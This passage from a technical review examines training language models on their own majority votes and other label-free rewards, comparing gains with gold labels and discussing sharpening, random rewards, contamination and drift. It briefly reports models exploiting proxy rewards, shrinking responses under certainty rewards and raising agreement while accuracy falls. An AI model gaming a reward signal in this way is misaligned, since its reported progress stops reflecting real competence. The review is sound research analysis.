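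The "unsupervised" runs also made small use of gold labels. Prasad and colleagues set aside about 800 labelled problems from each of GSM8K and MATH to choose the voting threshold and decide which checkpoint to keep. A developer with no labelled answers would have had to guess at both choices.

### A fresh vote at every update

ScPO keeps its labels fixed for a whole round, while the online methods of 2025 take a new vote each time the model sees a problem. Zuo and colleagues call their version test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), and Shafayat and colleagues call theirs Self-Rewarded Training (SRT). Both use the loop described in the first section: sampling, voting and updating. The vote does not depend on a particular update rule, and Zuo and colleagues got similar learning curves with three reinforcement-learning algorithms.

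SRT uses REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts for the same prompt. In the eight-rollout example, a rollout ending in 12 gets an advantage of 1 − 4/7, or +0.43, and any other gets 0 − 5/7, or −0.71. GRPO gives larger advantages in the same proportion. Rollouts with no readable answer don't count in the vote, and a prompt drops out of the update if none of its rollouts has one. The vote adds almost no computation, because reinforcement learning with gold labels also needs a group of rollouts.

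Shafayat and colleagues expect the loop to help as long as the vote is more accurate than the average rollout. They describe this as a gap between generation and verification, meaning that the model is better at recognising a good answer among its attempts than at producing one.

Zuo and colleagues trained the model on each benchmark's questions, without the answers, and then tested it on the same questions. The table shows the model's accuracy on a single attempt before and after training.

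| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode off | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The gains are large in mathematics and small on the multiple-choice science questions of GPQA, where one model got slightly worse. Models that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning also improved. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, for example, went from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME. But a model needs some ability to begin with. Mistral-Nemo solved 0.8% of AIME problems before training and none afterwards.

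Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of MATH-500's five difficulty levels. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest level but only from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. The average response on the easiest level shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. The untrained model had written its longest responses to the easiest problems, which looks like rambling. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so part of the gain probably came from the model learning to finish its answers within that limit.

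The trained models became more accurate than their original votes. Before training, a vote over 64 rollouts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 66.4% of MATH-500 right. After training, a single rollout was more accurate than that on average, and a vote got 85.2% right. Such a large gain would be surprising from one round of imitating the original votes, but it is less so from an online loop, where the labels can improve along with the model.

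### Comparisons with gold labels

Researchers usually test these methods by training two copies of the same model, one on votes and one on correct answers. Zuo and colleagues did this on MATH-500 and found that TTRL performed almost as well as a model trained on the test answers. This shows that votes can be an efficient way to adapt to a fixed set of questions. Testing on new questions is more informative about training in general.

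Shafayat and colleagues made that comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained it separately on 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, and DAPO, then tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, another American competition. With MATH or the old AIME problems, SRT's best accuracy matched that of training on gold labels to within statistical uncertainty. With the harder DAPO problems, SRT reached about 75% of the accuracy that training on gold labels eventually achieved, then declined sharply with further training.

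The 75% figure makes the DAPO result look a little better than it was, because it includes the accuracy the model had before training. At its best, SRT roughly doubled the starting accuracy. If the starting accuracy is 1, SRT reached about 2 and training on gold labels reached about 2/0.75, or 2.67. The gains were about 1 and 1.67, so SRT delivered roughly 60% of the improvement that gold labels did.

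A later version of the paper covers more models, and Wilson and colleagues read approximate scores from one of its charts. The next table lists these scores alongside the ScPO result and one from Wilson and colleagues' own experiment. The ScPO row uses GSM8K, and the others use MATH-500. All the gains are in single-attempt accuracy.

| Method and model | Training problems | Gain from votes | Gain from gold labels | Share |
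|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScPO, Llama-3 8B | GSM8K and generated problems | 22.7 points | 23.1 points | 98% |
| SRT, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 35.5 | 35 | about 100% |
| SRT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Big-Math | 5.8 | 6.3 | 92% |
| SRT, DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH | 3.4 | 4.5 | 76% |
| SRT, Qwen3-14B-Base | DAPO | 19 | 34.5 | 55% |
| Majority vote, Qwen3-4B-Base | DeepScaleR | 23.7 | 26.2 | 90% |

DAPO stands out again, with a different model and a different test. The SRT scores come from the end of each run, so the 55% may reflect some decline from an earlier peak. The 76% is weak evidence because it rests on a difference of about one point. A similar calculation for TTRL gives about 110%, but Wilson and colleagues warn that this is too high because TTRL trained on the evaluation questions, while the gold-label models used for comparison trained on other problems.

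The experiment in the bottom row is the most tightly controlled. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice from the same starting point, with the same 256 prompts at every step and 16 rollouts per prompt, and changed only the reward. After 20 steps, when the model answered once, the accuracy gain from vote labels was 90% of the gain from gold labels. But when the model took a vote over 64 rollouts, accuracy rose by 2.6 points with vote labels and 9.9 points with gold labels.

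The choice of measure matters because near parity in single-attempt accuracy can hide a much larger gap in accuracy under voting. Shafayat and colleagues likewise found that training on unlabelled test questions improved the vote over 32 rollouts only modestly. The rise from 66.4% to 85.2% under TTRL is evidence against this pattern, though that model also had to unlearn a lot of rambling. Wilson and colleagues' main comparison is also short, and differences between random seeds were large enough to make the gap at step 10 uncertain.

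### Why a wrong label can still give mostly right rewards

TTRL helped on AIME even though only 37% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority votes were correct when Zuo and colleagues began training it. This percentage is the label accuracy. The reward accuracy, which is the share of rollouts that received the same reward a gold label would have given, was 92%.

If the vote is right, every reward is right. If it is wrong, two kinds of rollout get the wrong reward: those that match the false label get 1 instead of 0, and the correct ones get 0 instead of 1. A rollout with any other wrong answer gets 0, as it should. On a mislabelled prompt, therefore,

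$$\text{reward accuracy} = 1 - s_w - s_c$$

where $s_w$ is the share of rollouts with the winning wrong answer and $s_c$ is the share with the correct one. Zuo and colleagues call the rewards that come out right in this way a "Lucky Hit".

On AIME, 8% of all rewards were wrong, and all of these fell on the 63% of prompts with wrong labels. On those prompts, about 0.08/0.63 = 13% of rollouts got the wrong reward, or about eight in a group of 64. For example, seven rollouts might have given the wrong answer that became the label, while one was correct and 56 gave other wrong answers. This spread is consistent with Zuo and colleagues' finding that the untrained model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its outputs.

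This works only when scattering is strong. In the earlier example with eight rollouts, $s_w$ is 5/8 and $s_c$ is 2/8, so only one reward in eight is right.

Reward accuracy overstates how useful the rewards are. The model got 12.9% of AIME right before training, so giving every rollout a reward of zero would have been about 87% accurate, only about five points below 92%. The model would have learned nothing from those rewards, because every advantage would have been zero.

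The few wrong rewards also have a disproportionate effect on training. Suppose GRPO trains on all 64 rollouts in the example above. The seven that match the false label each get an advantage of about +2.9, and the other 57 each get about −0.35. Those 57 include the one correct rollout, which would have received about +7.9 with a gold label. Although 88% of the rewards on this prompt are right, training reinforces only wrong answers.

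*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related criticism that a majority vote discards the distribution of answers, so an answer that almost won gets the same zero reward as one that appeared once. The paper supports this with an inequality showing that the vote's reward cannot carry more information about correctness than the rollout itself. Much the same inequality would hold for any reward computed from the rollouts, so it is not a strong argument against voting in particular. The practical complaint about answers that almost won is stronger. Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Beyond Majority Voting*, also observe that correct solutions to complex reasoning tasks are often in the minority, and that voting undervalues them.

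The lucky rewards should become rarer as the model's answers become less varied. During training on AIME, label accuracy rarely exceeded 50%, while reward accuracy stayed above 75%. If label accuracy were 50% and reward accuracy 75% at the same time, half of the rollouts on mislabelled prompts would get the wrong reward, compared with 13% at the start.

### Why errors can cancel across a batch

Training on wrong labels works well even if those labels make wrong answers more likely. To explain this, Wilson and colleagues argue that we should look at whole batches instead of single prompts. Each update sums the gradients from many prompts and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. With 64 to 128 prompts in a batch, a prompt's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem, and the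 harm depends on whether the errors from many wrong labels add up.

Let $e_i$ be the difference between the vote's gradient and the gold gradient on prompt $i$. It is zero wherever the vote is right. Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $B$ prompts have wrong labels and that their errors have typical length $s$ but point in unrelated directions. Their sum then grows like a random walk, with a length of about $s\sqrt{\varepsilon B}$. The gold gradients share a common component $\mu$, because habits that help on one problem often help on others, so their sum grows in proportion to $B$. In a large batch,

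$$\frac{\text{length of total error}}{\text{length of gold update}} \approx \frac{s\sqrt{\varepsilon B}}{B\,\lVert\mu\rVert} = \frac{s}{\lVert\mu\rVert}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{B}}$$

Quadrupling the batch halves the relative error, no matter how often the labels are wrong. But if the errors share a direction, their sum also grows in proportion to $B$, so a larger batch does not help.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues calculated both updates from the same rollouts on five Qwen and Llama models. After correcting for the random choice of prompts, they found that the updates pointed in the same direction to within measurement error. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors on different prompts were no more aligned than the gradients from a random reward.

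They also damaged gold labels on purpose and found that the pattern of the errors mattered far more than their number. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the average direction of the update unchanged. Flipping about the same number by a single rule, penalising the longest correct responses and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, cut the cosine between the damaged update and the gold update from 1 to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31% of the rewards, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

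This is compatible with the finding that reasoning makes wrong answers cluster, because that finding concerns rollouts on a single problem. A model could settle on a different wrong number in each of 100 problems, and the resulting parameter updates could still have little in common. A preference for option B in multiple-choice questions, however, could push every update in the same direction. Shared errors of that kind might help explain the weak GPQA results, though none of these experiments tested this.

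Wilson and colleagues' main comparison excluded prompts on which every rollout was wrong. On these prompts, a gold label gives no update, but voting still rewards the most common wrong answer. When they put these prompts back for Qwen3-4B-Base, the average direction of the update hardly changed, but the component of the batch update perpendicular to the gold update grew from 0.43 to 0.75 of the gold update's length. Hard training sets contain more of these prompts, which may be one reason voting does worse on DAPO.

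Agreement at each step also does not guarantee that two training runs reach the same result. Training on gold labels still ended with much higher voting accuracy, and doubling the batch to 512 prompts did not close the gap. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the gap must come from something their analysis of single updates does not capture.

### Programs instead of numbers

All of these comparisons use problems with short answers. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that computer programs are harder to compare. Two correct programs can look completely different, so a vote over their text would find almost no agreement. One could run every program on the same inputs and vote on the outputs, but that requires suitable inputs and a safe place to run the code. Gold labels are also harder to produce for code, because a test suite takes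 much more work to write than a single number.

Jin and colleagues therefore tested rewards based on the model's certainty instead of majority votes. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems with four such rewards: self-certainty, token entropy, the average log-probability of the chosen tokens, and the gap between the two most likely tokens at each step. They compared these with GRPO using real test cases.

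Rewarding certainty gave good results early in training. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems, the entropy reward peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps, while GRPO reached 15.4% at step 100. But scores for all four certainty rewards then levelled off or declined, and the self-certainty model had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. With a longer response limit, GRPO scored 17.9% at step 80, compared with 14.7% for the best of the four certainty rewards.

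The models learned to write shorter responses, which fell from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, compared with about 5,300 under GRPO. All four rewards were averaged per token, but this did not remove the incentive to be brief. Starting GRPO from a model already trained on self-certainty did not help significantly either.

Jin and colleagues recommend putting effort into real tests where possible and using certainty rewards only early in training. Their results support that advice for certainty rewards on a small model. They are much weaker evidence about majority votes on code, which would first require a workable definition of agreement.

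## What a model learns when it is rewarded for agreeing with itself

A model trained on its own votes receives only the questions from outside, yet its accuracy can rise by 20 points or more. One explanation is that the model already gives the right answer some of the time, and training makes it do so more often. Researchers use the term "sharpening" for this shift in probability towards answers the model already favours. A mathematical derivation for majority votes by He et al. shows how training can help, but also that the process does not favour correct answers as such.

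### How the leading answer takes over

The derivation starts from the solution to the KL-penalised objective given in the first section, which is the reference probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. A majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0, so rollouts that end in the leading answer gain a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ and the rest gain nothing. If the leading answer starts with a total probability of $p$, it ends with

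$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In a full update, training continues on one set of labels until the objective reaches its maximum. Each full update multiplies the odds of the leading answer by the same factor. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is 2.72, so a share of 0.40 rises to 0.64 after one update, 0.83 after two and 0.93 after three.

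The formula does not depend on whether the leading answer is correct. In the clustered example from the second section, one wrong answer had 45% of the probability and the correct answer had 40%. If the vote always picks that wrong answer, three full updates raise its share from 45% to 69%, then 86%, then 94%, while the correct answer's share falls from 40% to 23%, then 10%, then 4%.

The calculation also depends on which reference model the KL penalty uses. He and colleagues reset the reference to the current model before each update. If the reference stayed at the original model, a second full update would change nothing, and the share in the first example would stop at 0.64. The choice of reference matters less at the values of $\beta$ that developers use. At $\beta = 0.001$ the factor is $e^{1000}$, so one full update puts practically all the probability on the leading answer with either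 reference. He and colleagues' default training runs had no KL term at all. The formula therefore predicts the direction of training better than its speed, which depends on how far each real update moves towards the full one.

Other rewards push the model in the same direction, but by different amounts. Under soft agreement, each rollout's reward is the share of rollouts that reach the same answer. A full update then multiplies the odds of the 45% answer against the 40% answer by $e^{0.05}$, or about 1.05, compared with 2.72 under majority voting when the 45% answer wins the vote. He et al. sketch a proof that the model sharpens whenever more probable responses earn higher rewards. Self-certainty does not meet that condition, but they expect it to sharpen the model too, because it favours distributions far from uniform.

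### Checking the theorem

He and colleagues extend the one-step formula to a theorem about long training. They assume that the most common answer never changes and that its share rises at every step. Under these assumptions, the share converges to 1, and the remaining gap shrinks geometrically at a rate of $e^{-1/\beta}$. In the limit, the model always gives the answer that was most common at the start, and the different lines of reasoning that lead to it keep their original proportions.

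Those two assumptions are not enough. A share could rise forever without passing 0.60 if it went from 0.40 to 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, with each increase half the size of the last.

The proof in the paper's appendix uses a stronger assumption, which does rule this out. Each step must cover at least a fixed fraction of the distance between the current share and the share that a full update would reach. If step $k$ covers a fraction $\eta_k$, and we write $\alpha = e^{1/\beta}$, the gap $\epsilon_k = 1 - p_k$ changes as follows:

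$$\epsilon_{k+1} = \epsilon_k\left(1 - \eta_k\,\frac{(\alpha-1)\,p_k}{1+(\alpha-1)\,p_k}\right)$$

Since $p_k$ never falls and $\eta_k$ never drops below its minimum, the bracket stays below some fixed number less than 1. The gap therefore converges to zero.

The stated rate also requires every update to be full, because as the share approaches 1, the bracket approaches $1 - \eta_k(1 - e^{-1/\beta})$, which equals $e^{-1/\beta}$ only when $\eta_k = 1$. With $\beta = 1$ and steps that cover a tenth of the distance, the gap eventually shrinks by about 6% per step, compared with 63% for full updates. Even full updates reach their rate gradually. In the example that starts at 0.40, the first three multiply the gap by 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41, and later factors approach 0.37.

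He and colleagues tested the assumptions by training on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. On each problem, the leading answer started with 7% to 15% of the rollouts, kept its lead throughout, and had 98.5% to 99.8% after 50 steps. Judging by their figures, the gap shrank by an average of 8% to 12% per step between steps 20 and 50, so the stronger assumption looks reasonable for these runs.

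It is harder to assume a stable winner in ordinary training, where He and colleagues used eight rollouts. An answer with a 7% share appears about once in every two groups of eight, so luck would decide many of the early votes. An answer that wins a few of them gains probability and becomes more likely to win again. The model would still sharpen, but it might not settle on the answer it originally favoured.

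A harsher experiment exposed a bigger gap between the theory and a real network. He and colleagues drew eight rollouts for each of 1,024 prompts, kept the labels fixed, and made 1,024 updates. The majority-vote reward reached 1, as the formula predicts, but accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC fell to zero. The formula does not predict this drop because it treats each prompt as a separate list of probabilities. A network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one question changes the answers to others.

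### Training on one problem at a time

This parameter sharing can also help. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems for 100 passes. Instead of votes, they used a certainty reward, the average log-probability of the tokens in a response. They then checked the model's answer when it took the most likely token at every step.

The model's answer went from wrong to right on two of the 25 problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it was already giving. On the two problems that improved, the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct even while the model's default answer was wrong, so the model was in effect more confident in its good attempts than in its usual ones. On the problem that got worse, the highest-reward rollout alternated between correct and incorrect.

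Next, they picked six problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong, and trained the model on one of them at a time. Training reinforced the errors on these problems, but the model's answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right.

This result is surprising, but the two test problems were selected. They were the same two that the model had gone from getting wrong to getting right when it trained on them directly, so it was already close to solving them, and a different small change to the parameters was enough to correct its answers. Two problems chosen this way cannot show how often the same change would make a right answer wrong.

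A test with majority votes also supports the finding. He et al. selected 32 DAPO problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and won more than 40% of the votes. During training, the majority answer matched the gold label on one or two problems at a few early steps, and on none after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved. The model could hardly have learned correct mathematics from these labels, so it must have learned something else that helps on contest problems.

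He et al. describe their methods as "amplifying existing preferences rather than discovering new knowledge". That is mostly right for the answers to the training problems, but less clear for everything else the model does. When training on one problem corrects the model's answer to another, the corrected answer didn't come from a label. But the model can now give in one attempt an answer it previously reached only sometimes, which a user would reasonably call an improvement in ability.

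### Why there can be something to extract

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that a model cannot create information about the right answers by processing its own outputs. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains why training can still help. A language model can easily compute the probability of a response it has already written, but finding the most probable response is much harder. In the worst case it is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. The model may therefore contain a good answer that ordinary sampling rarely finds. Training can do the search once and store the result in the parameters.

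They study a model that tries to produce its own most likely response, $y^*(x)$, and count a prompt as a success if the trained model gives that response with probability at least $1-\delta$. The difficulty depends on a quantity called coverage:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

If the most likely response has a probability of 1/50 on every prompt, $C$ is 50, and 50 samples miss that response about 36% of the time, while 150 samples miss it about 5% of the time. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that sampling many responses, keeping the most likely one and training the model to imitate it succeeds on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts. This takes roughly $C/\epsilon$ samples per prompt, up to a logarithmic factor, and enough prompts for the size of the model class. The proof assumes the class contains a model that can reproduce the selected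 responses.

They also prove that, in the worst case, any method that relies only on samples and their probabilities needs a total number of samples proportional to $C$. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can avoid this dependence if the model class has extra structure and, among other requirements, there is a clear margin between the most likely response and the runner-up.

The coverage condition is impractical for long reasoning if applied literally, because a response of 1,000 tokens can have a probability of about $10^{-46}$, as the second section showed. Huang, Block and colleagues offer a relaxed version that accepts responses close to the most likely one. Voting also eases the problem, because a final answer with a 40% share appears in two out of five samples on average, however improbable each individual chain is.

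The guarantee is about reaching the model's preferred response, whether or not that response is correct. Huang, Block and colleagues tested the link to correctness by sampling 50 responses per question from several models and choosing the one with the highest probability. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task they tried, but did not always beat taking the most likely token at every step. On some tasks, accuracy fell as the number of samples grew, partly because the highest-probability responses were short and left out useful reasoning. Choosing by majority vote generally worked better.

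Training on the selected responses raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini by 19% on MATH and 2% on GSM8K, relative to its accuracy with greedy decoding. Both figures come from the best checkpoint in each run, and identifying that checkpoint requires gold labels.

### Agreement between different questions

Majority voting treats each question separately. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, instead consider how well a model's answers to many questions fit together. Suppose that a policy assigns answer $a_i$ to question $s_i$. Its coherence is the log-probability of the whole set of answers, with each predicted from those before it:

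$$\chi = \sum_i \log_2 P(a_i \mid s_i;\ s_1, a_1, \dots, s_{i-1}, a_{i-1})$$

For example, a model that has accepted 17 × 3 = 51 might give a probability of 0.9 to 51/3 = 17. Accepting the second claim then takes 0.15 bits to encode, and rejecting it takes 3.3 bits. A set of answers is coherent if the model can encode it in few bits.

Qiu and colleagues connect this to the classical problem of learning from a few labels without overfitting. A model flexible enough to fit any $N$ labels may do badly on new questions, so the learner maximises accuracy on the labels minus a penalty for complexity:

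$$\text{penalty} = \sqrt{\frac{-2\log_2 P(\pi) + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $P(\pi)$ is the prior probability of the full set of answers and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. With 1,000 labels and $\delta = 0.05$, the penalty is 32 percentage points for a set of answers that takes 100 bits to encode under the prior, and 11 points for one that takes 10 bits. Qiu and colleagues prove that the prior closest to the distribution that generates the true answers optimises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. They argue that a pretrained language model is the best approximation available in practice.

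The theory applies exactly to debate between models and approximately to some self-labelling methods, including internal coherence maximization, an algorithm described in a later section. But the guarantee requires some labels, because the penalty has no finite value when $N = 0$. Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture about when coherence alone is enough. They also assume that the order of the questions doesn't affect the total, which is only approximately true for a language model given examples in its prompt.

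The guarantee also depends on the quality of the prior. A pretrained model approximates what people write, including their shared misconceptions, so a set of answers that all follow the same wrong rule can have a very short description under this prior.

Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, prove a guarantee that needs no labels. They call a model coherent if it gives the same distribution of answers to equivalent inputs, such as a question and its paraphrase. Their method replaces the original model $\pi_0$ with the nearest coherent model $\hat\pi$. They measure distance with a Bregman divergence $B$, a family that includes squared distance and KL divergence. If the ideal model $\pi^*$ is itself coherent, then

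$$B(\pi^* \,\|\, \hat\pi) \le B(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0) - B(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The model gets closer to the ideal by at least the distance it moved. For example, if it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on the original question and 0.5 on the paraphrase, the nearest coherent model under squared distance gives 0.7 on both. The average squared error falls from 0.13 to 0.09, a drop of 0.04, which equals the average squared movement.

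However, a smaller divergence does not always mean higher accuracy. Suppose that on a question with two options, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 under one wording and 0.2 under the other. It prefers the correct answer under the first wording only. Replacing both probabilities with their average, 0.4, reduces the mean squared error from 0.40 to 0.36, but the model then prefers the wrong answer under both wordings.

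The proof also requires a convex family of models, meaning that a blend of any two members is also a member. Neural networks of a fixed size don't generally have this property. Mohri and colleagues' guarantee also doesn't apply to majority-vote training, because that training pushes the leading answer towards a probability of 1, while their projection changes the model as little as possible.

### Gains from random rewards

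These theories explain how agreement could improve a model, but they do not establish that agreement caused the measured gains. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, some of which were unrelated to correctness. The table gives the gain in accuracy on MATH-500.

| Training signal | Gain |
|---|---|
| Gold labels | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
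| One training example | 26.0 |
| Incorrect labels | 24.1 |
| Random rewards | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

In the first two rows, the gain from votes is 93% of the gain from gold labels. But random rewards produced 74% of the gold-label gain. Subtracting the random-reward gain from both leaves 5.7 points for votes and 7.7 for gold labels, so votes delivered 74% of the remaining gain. This subtraction is crude, since the effects may not simply add up, but it shows how little of the total gain on this model depends on the labels. The same model produced several of the most impressive results in the previous section.

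In theory, random rewards should teach a model nothing, because each rollout's advantage is unrelated to its content and the average policy gradient is therefore zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, the part of GRPO that stops pushing a token's probability once it has changed by a set proportion. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 gets no further push once it reaches 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore restricts the growth of rare behaviour more than that of common behaviour. In Qwen2.5-Math, one common behaviour is reasoning in the style of computer code, which is correlated with correct answers.

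Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping under random rewards makes a model more certain, but find that greater certainty alone is not enough to improve it. They argue that the model's strength matters more, because a stronger model produces fewer wrong rollouts for random rewards to reinforce.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation with OLMo-2, an open model whose developers have released copies from many stages of its training. The study used one copy from the end of general pretraining and another from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected data. Both copies learned from the same rollouts with the same random rewards. With rollouts from the earlier copy, the average gains over 16 runs were 0.6 points for the earlier copy and 4.5 for the later one. With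 rollouts from the later copy, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. Because both copies learned from the same rollouts in each comparison, rollout quality cannot explain why the later copy gained more.

In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. After training with random rewards, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The training prompts contained no mathematics to solve, so the successful runs must have changed how the model used abilities it already had.

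Random rewards don't reliably produce this effect. Mao and colleagues used them to train 12 mid-training copies of OLMo-2, and the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Only three copies gained more than 10 points on average, and the largest average gain came from only four of that copy's eight runs.

### Format and memorised answers

Some of the improvement may come from learning how to present an answer. A grading program cannot credit an answer it cannot find. Majority-vote training teaches the expected format even when every pseudo-label is wrong, because a rollout without a readable answer cannot match the vote. This would help explain the gain from the 32 mislabelled DAPO problems, and could explain part of the gain from gold labels, which reward the same format.

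Chen and colleagues note that Qwen-Math models are highly sensitive to prompt formatting. Shao and colleagues' follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. If changing the prompt can do that, a low starting score is weak evidence that the model lacked the ability. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers with official or standardised results for the same models. They argue that training should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

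Memorisation could produce a similar pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes a test that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that many of the problems were in Qwen's training data. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

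Contamination would make majority voting in particular look more effective than it is. A model that has memorised an answer will tend to repeat it, so the vote will be right for reasons that do not extend to new problems. But contamination can't fully explain the gains from uninformative rewards, because Mao and colleagues generated their arithmetic problems themselves.

Results on models other than Qwen are more useful for judging votes. *Checking the Checkers* reports that random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo-2 in Shao and colleagues' experiments, and sometimes made them worse. But in the previous section's comparison, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained about six points from either votes or gold labels. Those gains are much smaller than Qwen's, but they are less likely to be an effect that any reward would produce. Adding a run that rewarded format alone would show how much of the gain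 from votes came from the votes themselves.

### Whether the model can solve more problems

One way to distinguish better use of old abilities from new ones is to give the model many attempts. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ rollouts is correct. If a single rollout succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). The problem is within the model's range, even though a single attempt almost always fails.

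Sharpening can raise accuracy on one attempt while reducing this range. Suppose a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 100% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 31% to 50%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. If He and colleagues' theorem held exactly on every training problem, the model would end up always giving the same answer to each, so extra attempts would make no difference.

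At least one of their experiments did not follow the theorem. They trained two models on AIME 2024 with majority votes, then compared the accuracy of a single attempt by each trained model with that of a vote over 1,024 rollouts from the original model. If training never changed the leading answer, the trained model could not beat that vote, apart from sampling error.

| Model | Original model, vote over 1,024 | Trained model, one attempt |
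|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

The larger model's advantage of 17.3 points equals about five of the 30 problems, so the leading answer must have changed from wrong to right on several problems during training. A plausible cause is that improvements on one problem carry over to others, which could turn a minority answer into the most common one.

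He et al. conclude that training enabled the model to solve a broader range of problems. The comparison does not establish that, because a correct answer can lose the majority vote and still appear many times among 1,024 rollouts. The relevant figure for the original model would be its pass@1,024. Huang, Block et al. found that their models almost always produced a correct answer at least once in 50 attempts, so those models had plenty of room to improve without solving any new problems. Their tasks were easier, though, and some were multiple-choice.

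The starting scores are also a reason for caution. He and colleagues report 33.2% for a vote over two rollouts from the 7B model, and such a vote is no more accurate than a single rollout if it breaks ties at random. Zuo and colleagues report a starting score of 12.9% for the same model on the same 30 problems. Differences in the prompt or evaluation settings probably account for much of the gap, which is larger than the improvement over the 1,024-rollout vote.

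Wilson and colleagues' comparison, described in the previous section, points to a narrower gain. Training on votes and training on gold labels improved single-attempt accuracy by similar amounts, but gold labels improved accuracy under voting far more. The comparison didn't measure pass@k either, but it suggests that the two kinds of training produce different distributions of answers. This difference could matter a great deal if the training loop keeps running. A correct answer that appears in 2% of rollouts can still win a later vote if the model improves, but not once it has disappeared from the rollouts.

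## Drift: how agreement rises while accuracy falls

A model that trains on its own votes can keep raising its reward long after its answers have stopped improving. Drift is the growing gap between reward and accuracy, and it can end in collapse. Researchers use "collapse" for several different failures, which can occur separately or together.

| Failure | What the outputs look like | Effect on accuracy |
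|---|---|---|
| Entrenched wrong answers | Rollouts on a problem share one wrong answer, but answers differ between problems | Limited to problems where a wrong answer led the vote |
| One answer to every prompt | The same final answer, whatever the question | Falls to the share of problems with that answer |
| Degenerate text | Very short, repetitive or incoherent responses | Usually falls, because the reasoning is gone |
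| Lost diversity | Rollouts follow the same approach to the same answer | May even rise for a single attempt, but voting and later training have fewer alternatives to draw on |

Sharpening makes the model's most common answer to each problem even more common, which explains why answers become entrenched and diversity falls. It does not explain why a model would give the same answer to unrelated questions.

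### Why a constant answer earns the maximum reward

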